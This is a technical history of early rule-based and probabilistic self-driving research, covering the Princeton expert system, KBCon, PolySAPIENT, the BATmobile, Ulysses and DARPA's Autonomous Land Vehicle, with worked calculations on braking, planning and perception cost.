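Niehaus and Stengel (1990), in *An expert system for automated highway driving*, described a program they had built at Princeton University to guide a car on a limited-access highway. They assumed the car already had sensors to detect the traffic, the signs and the shape of the road, and controllers to work the throttle, steering and brakes. The expert system took in the traffic situation, the signs and the driver's chosen strategy, and sent commands to the controllers.

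The inference engine used backward chaining, which suits a choice among a few manoeuvres because the program checks only the facts relevant to each. A separate compiler optimised the rule base to speed up reasoning.

According to Oza's *Probabilistic Models of Driver Behavior*, rule-based drivers of this kind first decided whether they faced an emergency, based on the distance to the vehicle in front and the difference in speed. In an emergency, safety was the only goal, and the car braked hard and steered away. If the road ahead was clear, the car drove at its preferred speed and pursued other goals, such as getting into the lane for its exit. If a vehicle was at an intermediate distance, the car could change lanes, provided that its exit was not close, the next lane was moving faster and the change was safe.

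Two simple formulas show what such a test has to measure:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

braking needed = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 50 metres behind a lorry travelling at 20. The car would hit the lorry in 5 seconds, but it can avoid this by braking at 1 metre per second squared. If the gap shrinks to 10 metres at the same speeds, the car has 1 second left and must brake at 5 metres per second squared, which most people would call an emergency. The time alone can mislead, because if the lorry had stopped 150 metres ahead, the collision would again be 5 seconds away, but the car would have to brake at 3 metres per second squared instead of 1.

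The programmer has to set a threshold between normal driving and an emergency. Oza warned that such thresholds can make a car oscillate. If the program brakes hard when the gap is under 10 metres and accelerates to its target speed when the gap is larger, the car may keep switching between the two. The actions on either side of the threshold therefore need to be similar, and the threshold has to change with traffic conditions.

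Computer scientists at Tufts University reviewed the Princeton system in the Federal Highway Administration's *Knowledge Based Systems and Learning Methods for AHS* (1995), a study for the US Automated Highway System programme. They called its rules "clear and compelling" and reported that it had performed well in a simulator. But they criticised it for requiring programmers to define every situation in advance, even "waiting for a gap in left lane". The system also appeared unable to plan more than one manoeuvre at a time, so it could pass a slow vehicle or leave the highway but could not work out beforehand whether it had room to do both.

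### Bracing for the worst

The first Princeton system was designed for inputs without errors. *Rule-based guidance for highway driving in the presence of uncertainty* (Niehaus and Stengel, 1994) extended it to handle uncertain information. According to *A Three-Level Control Architecture for Autonomous Vehicle Driving* (Miura, Ito and Shirai, 1997), the Princeton researchers used a Kalman filter to estimate a range of likely movements for each nearby vehicle. Their program then chose a plan that would be safe in the probable worst case.

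Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, and a car in the next lane is 8 metres ahead, travelling at 20 metres per second. The program estimates a 20 percent chance that the slower car is about to pull out. The faster car needn't brake if the slower one stays in its lane, but if it pulls out, the faster car must brake at 10² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 6.3 metres per second squared, to avoid a collision. That is close to full braking.

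Averaging the two cases gives 0.2 × 6.3, or about 1.3 metres per second squared, which is too gentle to prevent a collision and unnecessary if the other car stays where it is. Waiting half a second to find out would shrink the gap to 3 metres, and the car would have to brake at about 17 metres per second squared, which no ordinary car can do. A program that plans for the probable worst case therefore brakes fully at once.

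If the program brakes in this example, it will be wrong four times out of five, and sudden braking is dangerous for the car behind. How cautious the program is depends on the cut-off for counting an event as probable. At 10 percent it brakes in this example, and at 25 percent it drives on.

### Overtaking before an exit

Miura and colleagues, at Osaka University, wrote a program for the combination that the Princeton system could not plan, which was to overtake slower traffic and still reach the exit. It gave each choice a cost. A late arrival cost the square of the number of seconds late, and an early one cost nothing. Changing lanes had a fixed cost of its own, to represent the risk. The car overtook if

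cost of arriving late by staying > cost of arriving late after overtaking + cost of changing lanes

In their tests, the cost of changing lanes was 225, the same as arriving 15 seconds late.

Suppose the slow lane is moving at 80 km/h and the fast lane at 100, and the exit is 2 kilometres ahead. In the fast lane, the car gains 1 metre on the slow traffic for every 5 metres it drives. To pass three vehicles and have room to move back, it has to gain 200 metres, which takes 1,000 metres of road. Moving back takes about another 110 metres, so the car can still make the exit. It would arrive in 81 seconds, compared with 90 if it stayed in the slow lane.

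| Time left to arrive punctually | Cost of staying | Cost of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| 75 seconds | 15² = 225 | 6² + 225 = 261 |
| 70 seconds | 20² = 400 | 11² + 225 = 346 |

With 75 seconds left the car stays in its lane, and with 70 it overtakes.

The program also allowed for the chance that the manoeuvre would fail, because there might be no gap to return to or too little road before the exit. Where other vehicles blocked the car's view, the program used the typical spacing of traffic at that speed to estimate where the hidden vehicles were. If the attempt has a 50 percent chance of success and failure means arriving after 90 seconds, the expected arrival time is 85.5 seconds. With 70 seconds left, overtaking then has a penalty of 15.5² + 225, or about 465, and the car stays where it is. The chance of success would have to be about 75 percent for the attempt to be worthwhile.

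Planning like this takes computing time, so a higher level of the program started it only when something relevant happened, such as traffic in the lane slowing down or the exit getting closer.

Miura and colleagues compared the program with two simpler drivers in 20 simulated runs each. The target time was 135 seconds.

| Driver | Average time | Lane changes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka program | 130.5 s | 1.6 | 240.0 |
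| Overtakes whenever the next lane is faster | 121.9 s | 2.6 | 293.8 |
| Never overtakes | 158.0 s | 0 | 522.1 |

The program scored best, but on a measure it was designed to minimise. If the measure had not counted lane changes, the aggressive driver would probably have scored best in the same runs. The simulated road was also simple, with two lanes and a left lane that was always faster.

### KBCon

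The Tufts researchers built their own prototype, KBCon (Knowledge Based Controller), under a subcontract from the defence company Raytheon. KBCon chose which lane to use and which vehicles to keep a distance from, and left steering and speed to a conventional controller. The researchers used AI sparingly because they considered most of its methods hard to verify to the standard highway safety requires.

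KBCon had rules for predicting what other vehicles would do. One detected vehicles drifting out of their lanes. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide has 0.9 metres to spare on each side when centred. If the car was more than 80 percent of that distance, or 0.72 metres, to the left of centre and was not moving back, the rule added the fact that the car might soon occupy the lane to its left.

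If another vehicle might occupy the same lane as KBCon's car and was within 25 metres, another rule added the fact that the two might collide, and the program re-evaluated its plan. If the vehicle was between 25 and 500 metres ahead, KBCon instructed the controller to keep a safe distance from it. These rules applied whether a gust of wind, a careless driver or a mechanical fault had caused the drift.

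KBCon also had a planner, because the researchers did not believe that prepared responses could cover every case. It assembled manoeuvres from simpler actions, some in sequence and some in parallel. To change lanes, for example, the car would stay in its lane while it looked for a gap and announced the lane change by radio, then move over. The planner searched through possible plans, simulated each one and chose the first that reached the destination without a collision. If another vehicle strayed into the car's path, the planner made a new plan.

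Planning took less time than the researchers had feared, but only because they had kept the number of options small. With five options at each step, there are 125 possible plans of three steps and nearly 10 million of ten. The researchers could not say whether a complete planner would respond in time, and they judged that planning research could not yet meet the demands of an automated highway. They thought the rules, by contrast, could probably run in real time, but they had put most of their effort into design and had not tested KBCon extensively, even in their own simulator.

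### The number of situations

Together, the Tufts findings and the objections of other researchers make up an argument against leaving a car to drive by written rules:

1. Traffic produces more situations than programmers can foresee.
2. Rules that work separately can fail together.
3. Rules need facts, while sensors supply uncertain measurements.
4. Nobody can show that a set of rules handles every dangerous case.

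The Tufts researchers illustrated the point about situations with two examples, a moose walking onto the highway and a refrigerator falling off a truck. They added that millions of vehicles would differ in age, equipment and maintenance, and that some would always be breaking down. Any of these events could happen in any arrangement of traffic.

The Federal Highway Administration study describes a planner for Mazda that had 140 rules and divided the area around the car into 12 regions. If each region can be empty or hold a slow, medium or fast vehicle, there are 4¹², or almost 17 million, possible arrangements.

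A single rule can cover a huge number of traffic arrangements, so the planner wasn't necessarily missing millions of rules. One Mazda rule told the car to wait if it was about to change lanes and a fast vehicle was approaching in a particular region behind it. The rule ignored the other 11 regions, so it applied to about 4 million arrangements. The planner worked well in simulations of a two-lane highway. A car also has few responses to most surprises. A rule to brake for any large object in the lane covers a moose or a refrigerator, even if the programmer never thought of either.

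Exceptions make it hard to choose a manoeuvre by written rules. Braking for a large object is wrong if a truck is close behind and the next lane is empty, and steering into that lane is wrong if it ends just ahead. A programmer has to anticipate each exception and write another rule for it. KBCon's planner was meant to handle such cases by simulating the consequences of each manoeuvre, but it could only simulate events that its model of the world included.

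Engineers at PATH, a research programme based at the University of California, Berkeley, tried instead to reduce the number of situations a car could face. Their simulated cars travelled on a highly organised highway and requested permission from one another before changing lanes. Each manoeuvre then needed only a short fixed procedure, although a separate system had to handle faults. The Tufts researchers doubted that a real highway would stay so orderly, because cars last 10 to 15 years and those sharing a road would therefore run different generations of software.

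### Rules that interfere with each other

A set of 140 rules contains 9,730 pairs. The rules in most pairs don't interact, but a programmer who changes one rule has to work out which others it affects.

Under KBCon's published rules, if one vehicle is 26 metres ahead and another is 60 metres ahead in the same lane, the program keeps its distance from the nearer one, and a tidying-up rule removes the farther one from consideration. If the nearer vehicle slows and the gap falls to 24 metres, the distance-keeping rule no longer applies to it. The controller would then appear to have instructions to keep its distance from the farther vehicle, until the planner dealt with the possible collision. In slow traffic, where cars often follow each other at less than 25 metres, the collision warning would be on most of the time. The researchers acknowledged that the fixed 25-metre threshold was a simplification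 and that the distance should depend on speed.

Sukthankar designed PolySAPIENT to limit this kind of interference. *Distributed Tactical Reasoning Framework for Intelligent Vehicles* (Sukthankar, 1998) describes a separate module for each thing that mattered in traffic, such as the vehicle ahead or an approaching exit. Each module voted for or against the possible actions, and could veto one outright. An arbiter, a program with no knowledge of driving, combined the votes and chose the action. The modules did not interact directly, so a programmer could add a new one without rewriting the rest. They could also use different methods internally.

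Suppose that the car is behind a slow vehicle, 2 kilometres before its exit:

| Module | Move left | Stay in lane |
|---|---|---|
| Slow vehicle ahead | +6 | −2 |
| Exit | −3 | +2 |
| Total | +3 | 0 |

The car moves left. At 500 metres from the exit, the exit module might give the move −9, which would bring its total to −3 and keep the car in its lane. If a vehicle is alongside, a third module vetoes the move whatever the total.

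Under voting, overtaking and leaving the highway still conflict, and the outcome depends on how many votes each module gets. Setting these numbers by hand would be slow, so Sukthankar adjusted the settings of several modules together with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many sets of values and favours those that score best. Someone still had to define a good score, and the result could only be as good as the simulated traffic used to calculate it. Miura and colleagues thought the scheme suited tactical driving, which needs only fairly short-term predictions.

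### Uncertain facts

Even a sound rule can select the wrong manoeuvre if the sensors misjudge its conditions. If a rule has four conditions and the sensors judge each one correctly 95 percent of the time, independently, all four are correct only about 81 percent of the time.

Researchers at Berkeley designed the BATmobile, or Bayesian Automated Taxi, to reason with probabilities from the start. *The BATmobile* (Forbes, Huang and colleagues, 1995) presented this as a sound way to deal with sensor noise, sensor failure and uncertainty about other drivers. The system used Bayesian networks, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that directly influence it. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations, but if each depends on three others, the tables need only 20 × 2³ = 160 numbers. This also makes the number of possible situations more manageable.

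*Decision-Theoretic Reasoning for Traffic Monitoring and Vehicle Control* (Wellman and Russell, 1995) describes how the program kept a separate network for each vehicle it tracked. Some variables stood for sensor readings, such as position and speed, and others for things no sensor could measure, such as whether the driver intended to change lanes. Each network updated its estimates much as a Kalman filter does, but without assuming that the possibilities formed a single bell curve. It could therefore predict that a vehicle approaching debris would go left or right but not straight on.

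The following invented numbers show how this differs from a KBCon rule. Suppose that 5 percent of drivers are about to change lanes, that 70 percent of those drift sideways first, and that 10 percent of other drivers also drift. After the program sees a car drift, the chance that its driver is changing lanes is

0.05 × 0.7 ÷ (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 27 percent

KBCon's drift rule would treat this car as changing lanes, but the network can wait for more evidence, such as a turn signal. If 60 percent of drivers changing lanes use their turn signal and the program detects a signal on only 2 percent of other cars, detecting one raises the chance that this car is changing lanes to about 92 percent.

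However, the BATmobile still used written rules, and probabilities improved the facts those rules worked from. Wellman and Russell report that it chose its actions with a simple decision tree, a set of rules arranged as a series of questions. Oza, who worked on the same project, listed the weaknesses of such trees, which people had to build by hand and fill with thresholds. A follow-up, *Feasibility Study Of Fully Autonomous Vehicles Using Decision-theoretic Control*, looked at using rewards and penalties to learn which action to choose instead.

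Computing time was another concern. Wellman and Russell found that an ordinary Pentium-class processor could run their models in real time, while Miura and colleagues expected computing time to rise steeply in more complicated traffic.

### Showing that the rules are safe

The Tufts researchers expected only one fundamental obstacle to enlarging KBCon's rules to a realistic size, which was validation and verification, or showing that a system does what it should. They considered this difficult for any AI system, and their survey supports them. For instance, they complained that the designers of another type of controller, which reacted to its surroundings without a detailed store of knowledge, could measure its success only by trying it in particular cases.

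Written rules had the advantage that people could read them. In the KBCon example above, a reader can see the gap at 25 metres in the rules themselves. A trained program can't be checked this way. The Tufts researchers recommended using reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to help engineers design controllers, but not to run inside a car.

The remedies for the other problems made verification harder. A planner can respond to an unforeseen situation, but nobody has checked the manoeuvre it chooses. Votes tuned by an algorithm are harder to justify than a rule with a stated reason. Designers therefore had to trade flexibility against the ability to examine the car's behaviour in advance, and none of these projects achieved both.

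### What the simulators supplied

All of these programs received a description of the traffic that no car of the time could have produced reliably.

| Program | Information it received |
|---|---|
| Princeton expert system | Traffic, signs and road shape, at first without errors |
| KBCon | Accurate position and speed of every vehicle within 500 metres |
| BATmobile | Readings from simulated sensors |
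| PolySAPIENT | Readings from simulated sensors based on real ones |
| Osaka program | Simulated camera measurements with errors, and no data on hidden vehicles |

KBCon assumed a range of 500 metres, about five times that of the Munich cars in 1994. It also assumed that every vehicle on the highway was automated.

Some researchers tried to narrow the difference. The Berkeley group tracked vehicles in real video, but from fixed cameras beside a highway. In *A Simulation and Design System for Tactical Driving Algorithms* (1996), Sukthankar, Hancock and colleagues modelled their simulator's sensors on those of the Navlab vehicles so that programs could move to a real vehicle with few changes. Miura, Itoh and Shirai proposed using sensor data to advise a human driver when to change lanes, leaving the final decision to the driver, in *Towards Intelligent Navigator That Can Provide Timely Advice*.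 Reece, whose Ulysses program decided where a robot driver should look, had stressed in 1992 that robots in complex surroundings need very good perception to choose the best action.

Simulated traffic was also easier than real traffic because other vehicles behaved as programmers had written them to, and hazards such as a moose on the road appeared only if someone had added them. Oza trained models of human drivers on simulated cars that followed a hand-written decision tree, so the models could learn only the behaviour in that tree.

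Rules generally handled ordinary motorway driving in simulation, and the Munich cars' supervised lane changes suggest that simple manoeuvre decisions could also work with real cameras in good conditions. Nobody had connected a full set of tactical rules to real perception and let it drive in traffic without a person approving its choices. Better perception would have made that test possible, but the rules would still have interfered with one another and been hard to verify, since both problems had already appeared when the rules were given perfect information.

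## Deciding where to look, and what seeing would cost

The programs that chose manoeuvres by written rules got a ready-made description of the traffic from a simulator. At Carnegie Mellon, Reece and his supervisor, Steven Shafer, tried to work out how much computing it would take to produce such a description from pictures, and how much of the description a driver needed. Their program, Ulysses, decided where to look as part of deciding how to drive. *A Computational Model of Driving for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reece and Shafer, 1991) set out its driving rules, and a year later Reece's thesis added estimates of the computing required.

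Designers of robot planners had usually assumed that perception could update the whole scene model whenever the planner needed it. Reece and Shafer called this "completely unrealistic" for many real tasks.

### Rules as limits on acceleration

Ulysses turned each traffic law or safety rule into a limit on the car's acceleration or its choice of lane. It recalculated the limits every 100 milliseconds and chose the highest acceleration that satisfied all of them.

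Most of the acceleration limits have the same form: the car must be going no faster than a certain speed when it reaches a certain point. At a red light, for example, the speed is zero and the point is the stop line. The highest speed the car can have now is then

highest speed now = √(speed at the point² + 2 × braking rate × distance to the point)

The program chose an acceleration that would bring the car to this speed by the next decision, a tenth of a second later. To leave a margin, it planned to brake at only about half the car's maximum rate. It also allowed for the vehicle in front braking as hard as possible at any moment, and took the point to be where that vehicle would stop.

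Suppose the car is travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) towards a crossroads where it has to turn left. It faces a yield sign, and another car is coming from the right. The planned braking rate is 4 metres per second squared, and the vehicle in front could brake at 8.

| Limit | Speed at the point | Distance to the point | Highest speed now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of 50 km/h | 13.9 m/s | 0 m | 13.9 m/s |
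| Vehicle in front, 22 m away at 5 m/s | 0 | 23.6 m | 13.7 m/s |
| Left turn | 4.5 m/s | 20 m | 13.4 m/s |
| Giving way to the car on the right | 0 | 18 m | 12.0 m/s |

The first three limits would let the car speed up. The last one equals the car's current speed, so the car has to start braking at 4 metres per second squared. Once the other car has gone, that limit disappears and the next-lowest one applies.

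Ulysses assumed that the road ended at the limit of its sensors' range and that a stopped vehicle stood in the lane there. Sensor range therefore capped its speed, much as the laser scanner's short range had limited the Autonomous Land Vehicle.

### The search at a crossroads

Each limit created a need to look for one kind of object in one place. For a left turn from a road with several lanes, the first version of Ulysses searched in this order:

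1. It traced its own lane to the junction, then looked for the next vehicle in the lane and for signs along the right side of the road.
2. It checked whether it could turn left from this lane, using the lane's position, overhead signs and arrows on the road.
3. It found a path across the junction, then looked for vehicles on or about to cross the path, and for traffic signals.
4. On each of the other roads, it looked for the nearest approaching car in every lane and for the sign facing that car.
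5. It looked for the lane, vehicles and signs on the road it would turn into.
6. It examined the neighbouring lane, ahead and behind, in case it needed to change lanes.

To decide who went first, Ulysses gave way to any car going too fast to stop, and ignored any car so far away that there was time to cross ahead of it. Otherwise it compared signs and signals. Drivers with a green light or no sign went first, then those with a yield sign, then those with a stop sign. If drivers ranked equally and at least one car was still moving, the program gave way to cars on the right and, when turning left, to oncoming cars.

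This comparison requires knowing which sign the other driver faces, so Ulysses had to check the backs of signs for an octagonal or triangular outline. Reece and Shafer discovered this need only after encoding the rules for junctions. They report that none of the descriptions of driving they had studied mentioned it, including Pennsylvania's official driver's manual.

### The simulated streets

Ulysses drove in PHAROS, the Public Highway and Road Simulator, which the two researchers had built for the purpose. PHAROS stored roads, lanes, markings, signs, signals and cars as symbols with a few numbers attached. A sign, for instance, had a type, an identifying number and a position along the road.

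PHAROS controlled the other cars, which the researchers called zombies. The zombies could read the simulator's data directly, including one another's internal states. This perfect information let them control their speed unrealistically well, so the researchers added an average delay of 0.8 seconds whenever a zombie switched between accelerator and brake. Ulysses ran as a separate program and could not read the data directly. It had to send requests, such as one for the next car in a given lane, and PHAROS returned the correct answer without analysing an image.

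The streets had no pedestrians or cyclists, and every road had marked lanes. A zombie could not leave its lane to get around a broken-down car.

### The cost of examining everything

For comparison, Reece imagined a general perception system that would find every road, marking, vehicle, sign and signal within 150 metres, in all directions, ten times per second. Nobody had built one, so he used published methods and Carnegie Mellon's experience with robot vehicles to estimate how much computation it would need.

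He first worked out how many pixels it would need. Small signs need pixels that each cover about a centimetre, and distant road surface needs even finer ones because the camera sees it at a shallow angle. Using the finest resolution everywhere would take about 14 billion pixels. But the ground and the maximum height of signs limit how far away an object can be in most directions, and nearer objects need less resolution, so the number came down to 81 million.

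The cost of interpreting one picture with P pixels was then the sum of three terms:

| Step | Operations | With 81 million pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring colour, edges, motion and so on at each pixel | 11,000 × P | 8.9 × 10¹¹ |
| Grouping pixels into features and comparing these | 1.1 × P² | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Matching features to models of objects | 0.000017 × P³ | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ |

The total is about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations per picture, or roughly 10²⁰ per second. Reece's example of a fast computer performed 10⁹ operations per second, so it was too slow by a factor of almost 10¹¹. Computers would have had to double in speed more than 36 times to be fast enough.

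The third term accounts for 99.9 percent of the total. Reece assumed one feature for every 100 pixels, which gives 810,000 features, and about 20 features in the model of each object. The system would compare all 810,000 with the first feature of a model, and 1 percent, or 8,100, would fit. For each of these, it would try all the others as the second feature, and again 1 percent would fit, leaving about 66 million pairs. It would then compare every pair with all the remaining features to find the third, and do the same for each of the other 17. The system would repeat this search for each of 84 models of signs, vehicles, markings and other objects.

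This procedure allows the corners of a single sign to be anywhere in the scene, even on opposite sides of the car. If the system instead divided the view into 1,000 tiles and compared features only within each tile, the third term would shrink by a factor of a million and the second by a factor of 1,000, for a total of about 1.7 × 10¹³ operations per picture. The tiles would have to overlap to catch objects on their borders, which would add some computing, but the system would still examine the whole scene with around 500,000 times less computing.

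Reece thought his figures could be wrong by several factors of ten, but argued that general perception would still be out of reach. The tiled version supports him for the computers of 1992, because it would still run about 170,000 times too slowly on his fast computer.

### Three ways to look less

Reece wrote three versions of Ulysses, each adding a way to reduce the search.

Ulysses-1 used routines that started from a known object to find the next one. To check for a car coming from the right at the second junction ahead, it followed its own lane to that junction, scanned right to find the other road, and searched along that road. A general system would have to find every car and every road, then work out which car was on which road. Each routine also used only as much resolution as its object required. The routines reduced the estimated computation to about 10¹⁷ operations per second.

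Ulysses-2 looked only for facts that could change its decision. It arranged its rules in an inference tree, which calculated the range of possible accelerations from the range of possible facts. One of Reece's examples, converted to metres per second squared, has three things still to check:

| Not yet checked | Lowest possible limit | Highest possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in front | −9 | +3 |
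| Speed-limit signs | −6 | +3 |
| Junction | +2 | +3 |

Ulysses-2 checked first for a vehicle in front, because that could require the hardest braking. If it found one that required braking at −7, it could stop looking, since no sign or junction could require more. If the lane was clear, it looked for signs next. At a red light, it ignored traffic on the other roads until the light changed. Near junctions it needed 10 to 1,000,000 times less computing than Ulysses-1, but it saved none on an open two-lane road, where it could rule out few facts.

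Ulysses-3 also stored what it had found and when. Signs don't move, so the program had to find each one only once. For a car on a side road, it calculated the earliest time the car could reach the junction. A car 100 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second and able to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, would need at least 5.5 seconds, so the program could skip more than 50 rounds of looking. Another car could change lanes in front at any moment, so Ulysses-3 kept checking for a vehicle ahead unless something else already required harder braking.

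Reece ran all three versions through the same five scenarios, including motorway-style overtaking and a junction with traffic lights. The versions gave the same acceleration and lane commands at the same times, so the later ones had skipped only information that made no difference. Most of the time, Ulysses-3 needed between 10⁸ and 10¹¹ operations per second.

### How much the estimate shows

Those figures are 9 to 12 orders of magnitude below 10²⁰, which is the saving Reece reported. *Control Of Perceptual Attention In Robot Driving* (Reece and Shafer, 1995) gives the same range. To get this range, the researchers' software calculated the area to be searched each time Ulysses called a routine and applied a version of the formula above. No one measured how much computation analysing a picture took.

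The range also leaves out peaks in computation. Every few seconds, Ulysses-3 had to examine a new stretch of road or a new junction, and it briefly needed as much computation as Ulysses-2. With these peaks averaged in, Reece put the reduction at just over five orders of magnitude. His fast computer would still have been more than 100,000 times too slow. He suggested spreading the work of each peak over several rounds while the car drove more slowly.

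Most of the remaining computation went into looking for lane lines up to 150 metres away. In one round near a junction, tracing three lanes on the other roads took 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations, while finding the cars in them took about 10⁹. Yet the Munich van had followed a motorway lane in 1987 with very little computing. Ten of its edge searches, repeated every 80 milliseconds, come to about 3.5 million additions and subtractions per second. Ulysses-3 needed 130 million operations per second just to find the lane directly in front of the car. The van had an easier task because it looked less far ahead and did not trace lanes on side roads. It also used a method made for lane edges, while Reece's formula assumed general-purpose recognition even for simple objects.

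Reece used an estimate by Moravec to suggest that human vision does much less processing than Ulysses required. People evidently drive without checking everything in Ulysses's rules, and Reece noted that they sometimes crash as a result.

The estimate is therefore better evidence of how hard perception looked to a specialist in 1992 than of how much computing driving needs. Reece recognised that someone might find a way to interpret part of the scene with little computing. He also pointed out that vision problems usually turned out harder than expected, as researchers at his own university had found when their first simple road-following methods failed in poor conditions.

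### Objects outside the rules

Ulysses could safely ignore a fact only if its rules covered everything that mattered. It had no rule about a box in the road, so it never looked for one. Reece assigned potholes and objects moving into the car's path to the operational level of driving, which he assumed had its own sensors and perception. He left that perception out of his estimate, though it might require watching the whole road ahead all the time.

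Sensor errors would also have mattered more in the later versions. Ulysses-1 looked for a stop sign ten times per second, so if it missed the sign once, it might find it on the next attempt. Ulysses-3 searched a junction for signs once and relied on the result. Because PHAROS always returned correct answers, the simulations could not reveal this weakness. Reece wrote that it was unclear what the program should do if there "may or may not be a Stop sign ahead."

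Adding rules for more hazards would make the car safer but could also make it very slow. If Ulysses had included a rule that children sometimes run into the street, its worst-case reasoning would have made it creep past every parked car in case a child was behind it. Human drivers mostly accept that risk. Reece thought a robot would have to do the same to drive at similar speeds, weighing the chance of an accident against the effort of looking and the delay from slowing down. He had no good way to estimate the probabilities and did not know how much weight to give an accident.

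## Joining the parts: the Autonomous Land Vehicle

A self-driving car has to find the road, detect obstacles and choose a path at the same time, using programs that exchange results while it is moving. DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled machine about 3 metres high, was the largest attempt of the 1980s to build such a system. Martin Marietta won the $10.6 million contract for it in August 1984.

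The Autonomous Land Vehicle was one of three applications in Strategic Computing, a programme that DARPA began in October 1983 and expected to cost $600 million over five years. The other two were an assistant for fighter pilots and a planning system for naval commanders. DARPA commissioned a history of the programme, also called *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), but stopped funding the book before it was finished. According to the book, Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted ambitious applications to "pull" research forward. The vehicle would need better vision programs, expert systems and parallel computers, so researchers would have to produce them.

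DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while the computers of 1983 could execute 30 to 40 million. Clint Kelly, the DARPA official who organised the project, asked vision researchers for a realistic schedule and then made their targets about 20 percent harder. They objected, but the compromise targets still exceeded what they thought possible.

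### From picture to steering command

Martin Marietta divided the software into three main parts. Perception turned sensor data into a scene model, reasoning used the model to plan a path, and control steered the vehicle along it.

In the full design, a person would give the vehicle a mission, and the reasoning program would plan a route on a digital map. It would then send the perception system instructions on what to look for, where to look and how long to take. In Leighty and Lane's description, if an obstacle blocked the way, the reasoning program would first search for a way around it, then try to plan a new route from the vehicle's current position, and request help from the human operator only if both failed.

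The first version was much simpler. In May 1985 the scene model, which Lowrie and colleagues call "symbolic", was just a list of points along the middle of the road. Each point had a position in metres and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The list also recorded when and where the camera had taken the picture, because the vehicle had moved on by the time the list was ready.

The reasoning program checked each new list against the path it had calculated from earlier ones:

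agreement = 1 − average of (offset × vision confidence ÷ 140)

total confidence = agreement × average vision confidence

The offset is the distance in metres between a new point and the old path. If every point has a vision confidence of 90 and lies 0.35 metres from the old path, the agreement is 0.775 and the total confidence is about 70. If the points lie 0.8 metres away, the total falls to about 44. The program discarded any scene model that scored below 50. This protected the vehicle from sudden errors in vision, but the program could also discard a correct scene model if the old path was wrong.

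### Driving between pictures

The control program needed to correct the steering every 40 milliseconds, but the vision programs of the time were about a thousand times slower. Martin Marietta's solution was a "reference trajectory", a stored path that the vehicle followed until the next one was ready. Gyroscopes and wheel sensors measured the vehicle's position, and the control program steered to bring it closer to the path.

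The stored path had to be long enough to cover two rounds of processing. While the computer analysed a picture, the vehicle followed the path from the previous picture. It then followed the new path while the computer analysed the next picture. The requirement was

speed × 2 × processing time < length of the path

The path had to be short because errors grew with distance. The engineers wanted the vehicle to stay within 0.5 metres of the centre of the road. They allowed 0.3 metres for imprecise steering, plus 2 centimetres for every metre of path. The longest usable path was therefore (0.5 − 0.3) ÷ 0.02 = 10 metres. About half of the 2 centimetres came from misalignment between the camera and the navigation sensors, and most of the rest came from errors in locating the road.

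At the planned speed of 5 km/h, or 1.4 metres per second, the computer had at most 10 ÷ (2 × 1.4) = 3.6 seconds to process each picture. The engineers set the vision program to produce a scene model every 2.4 seconds.

As a backup for the first demonstration, they also surveyed the test track to within 15 centimetres and stored the result as a map. If the vision program could not find the road, or the vehicle was about to run out of path, the reasoning program could make a path from the map. The rules allowed this for up to a quarter of the distance.

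### The May 1985 run

The vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, an average of about 3.5 km/h. Roland and Shiman report that it produced 238 scene models on the way, which gives

1,060 ÷ 238 = 4.5 seconds per scene model

1,016 ÷ 238 = 4.3 metres per scene model

The average interval was nearly twice the planned 2.4 seconds, perhaps partly because the program discarded some pictures without turning them into scene models. The vehicle travelled about 8.5 metres in two intervals, within the 10-metre limit. At the planned 5 km/h, it would have travelled more than 12 metres in that time, past the end of the 10-metre path.

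The vehicle drove 870 metres, or 86 percent of the course, under visual control, above the required 75 percent. The reasoning program overrode vision 18 times, mostly for less than a metre. If ten of the overrides were under a metre and the vehicle relied on the map for all 146 metres not driven under visual control, the other eight must have averaged at least 17 metres each. Vision worked with brief interruptions for most of the run, but the vehicle seems to have relied on the map for longer distances on a few stretches.

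DARPA claimed that the vehicle had driven 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle before it. That is reasonable if the comparison is with the Stanford Cart, but not if it includes the Tsukuba car, which had reached at least 10 km/h in the 1970s.

### The later demonstrations

DARPA had added the May run to the schedule late, and the next demonstration was only six months away. This time the vehicle was not allowed to use the map in place of vision. It had to slow down for a sharp bend, stop at a junction, turn around and drive back.

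| Date | Martin Marietta's planned milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km of road at 5 km/h | 1 km at an average of 3.5 km/h |
| November 1985 | 5 km of road with sharp corners at 10 km/h, using vision throughout | Passed, though the vehicle often behaved erratically |
| 1986 | 20 km of road with junctions and obstacles at 20 km/h | June: 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h. October: steered around obstacles, and separately reached 20 km/h on a clear stretch |
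| 1987 | 10 km across country at 5 km/h | Cross-country tests in August and December. November: up to 20 km/h on the road, and up to 8 km/h around plastic dustbins |

The targets differ between sources. Leighty and Lane, who worked for the army, list only 2 kilometres for 1985, 5 for 1986 and 5 for 1987. The vehicle came close to their 1986 distance but covered less than a quarter of Martin Marietta's. On either list, the 1986 milestone required the vehicle to drive at speed and handle obstacles together, and it had done these only separately. In November 1987 it did both in one demonstration, but it slowed down for the obstacles. The army's list continued to 1990, when the vehicle was supposed to drive 50 kilometres on roads at up to 50 km/h, but the project ended before then.

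The vehicle had become faster partly by driving farther on each picture. Turk and colleagues report that it could travel up to 18 metres between pictures at top speed, about four times as far as in May 1985. Two intervals would then need a path of 36 metres, and by the engineers' 1985 formula the error at the end of that path would be 0.3 + 0.02 × 36, or about 1 metre. The vehicle was 3 metres wide and the road 6 metres, so it had 1.5 metres to spare on either side when centred. That was enough on a clear road of known width, but the error would use up most of that space. Dickmanns's van, at 96 km/h with a cycle of 80 milliseconds, travelled only about 2 metres between pictures.

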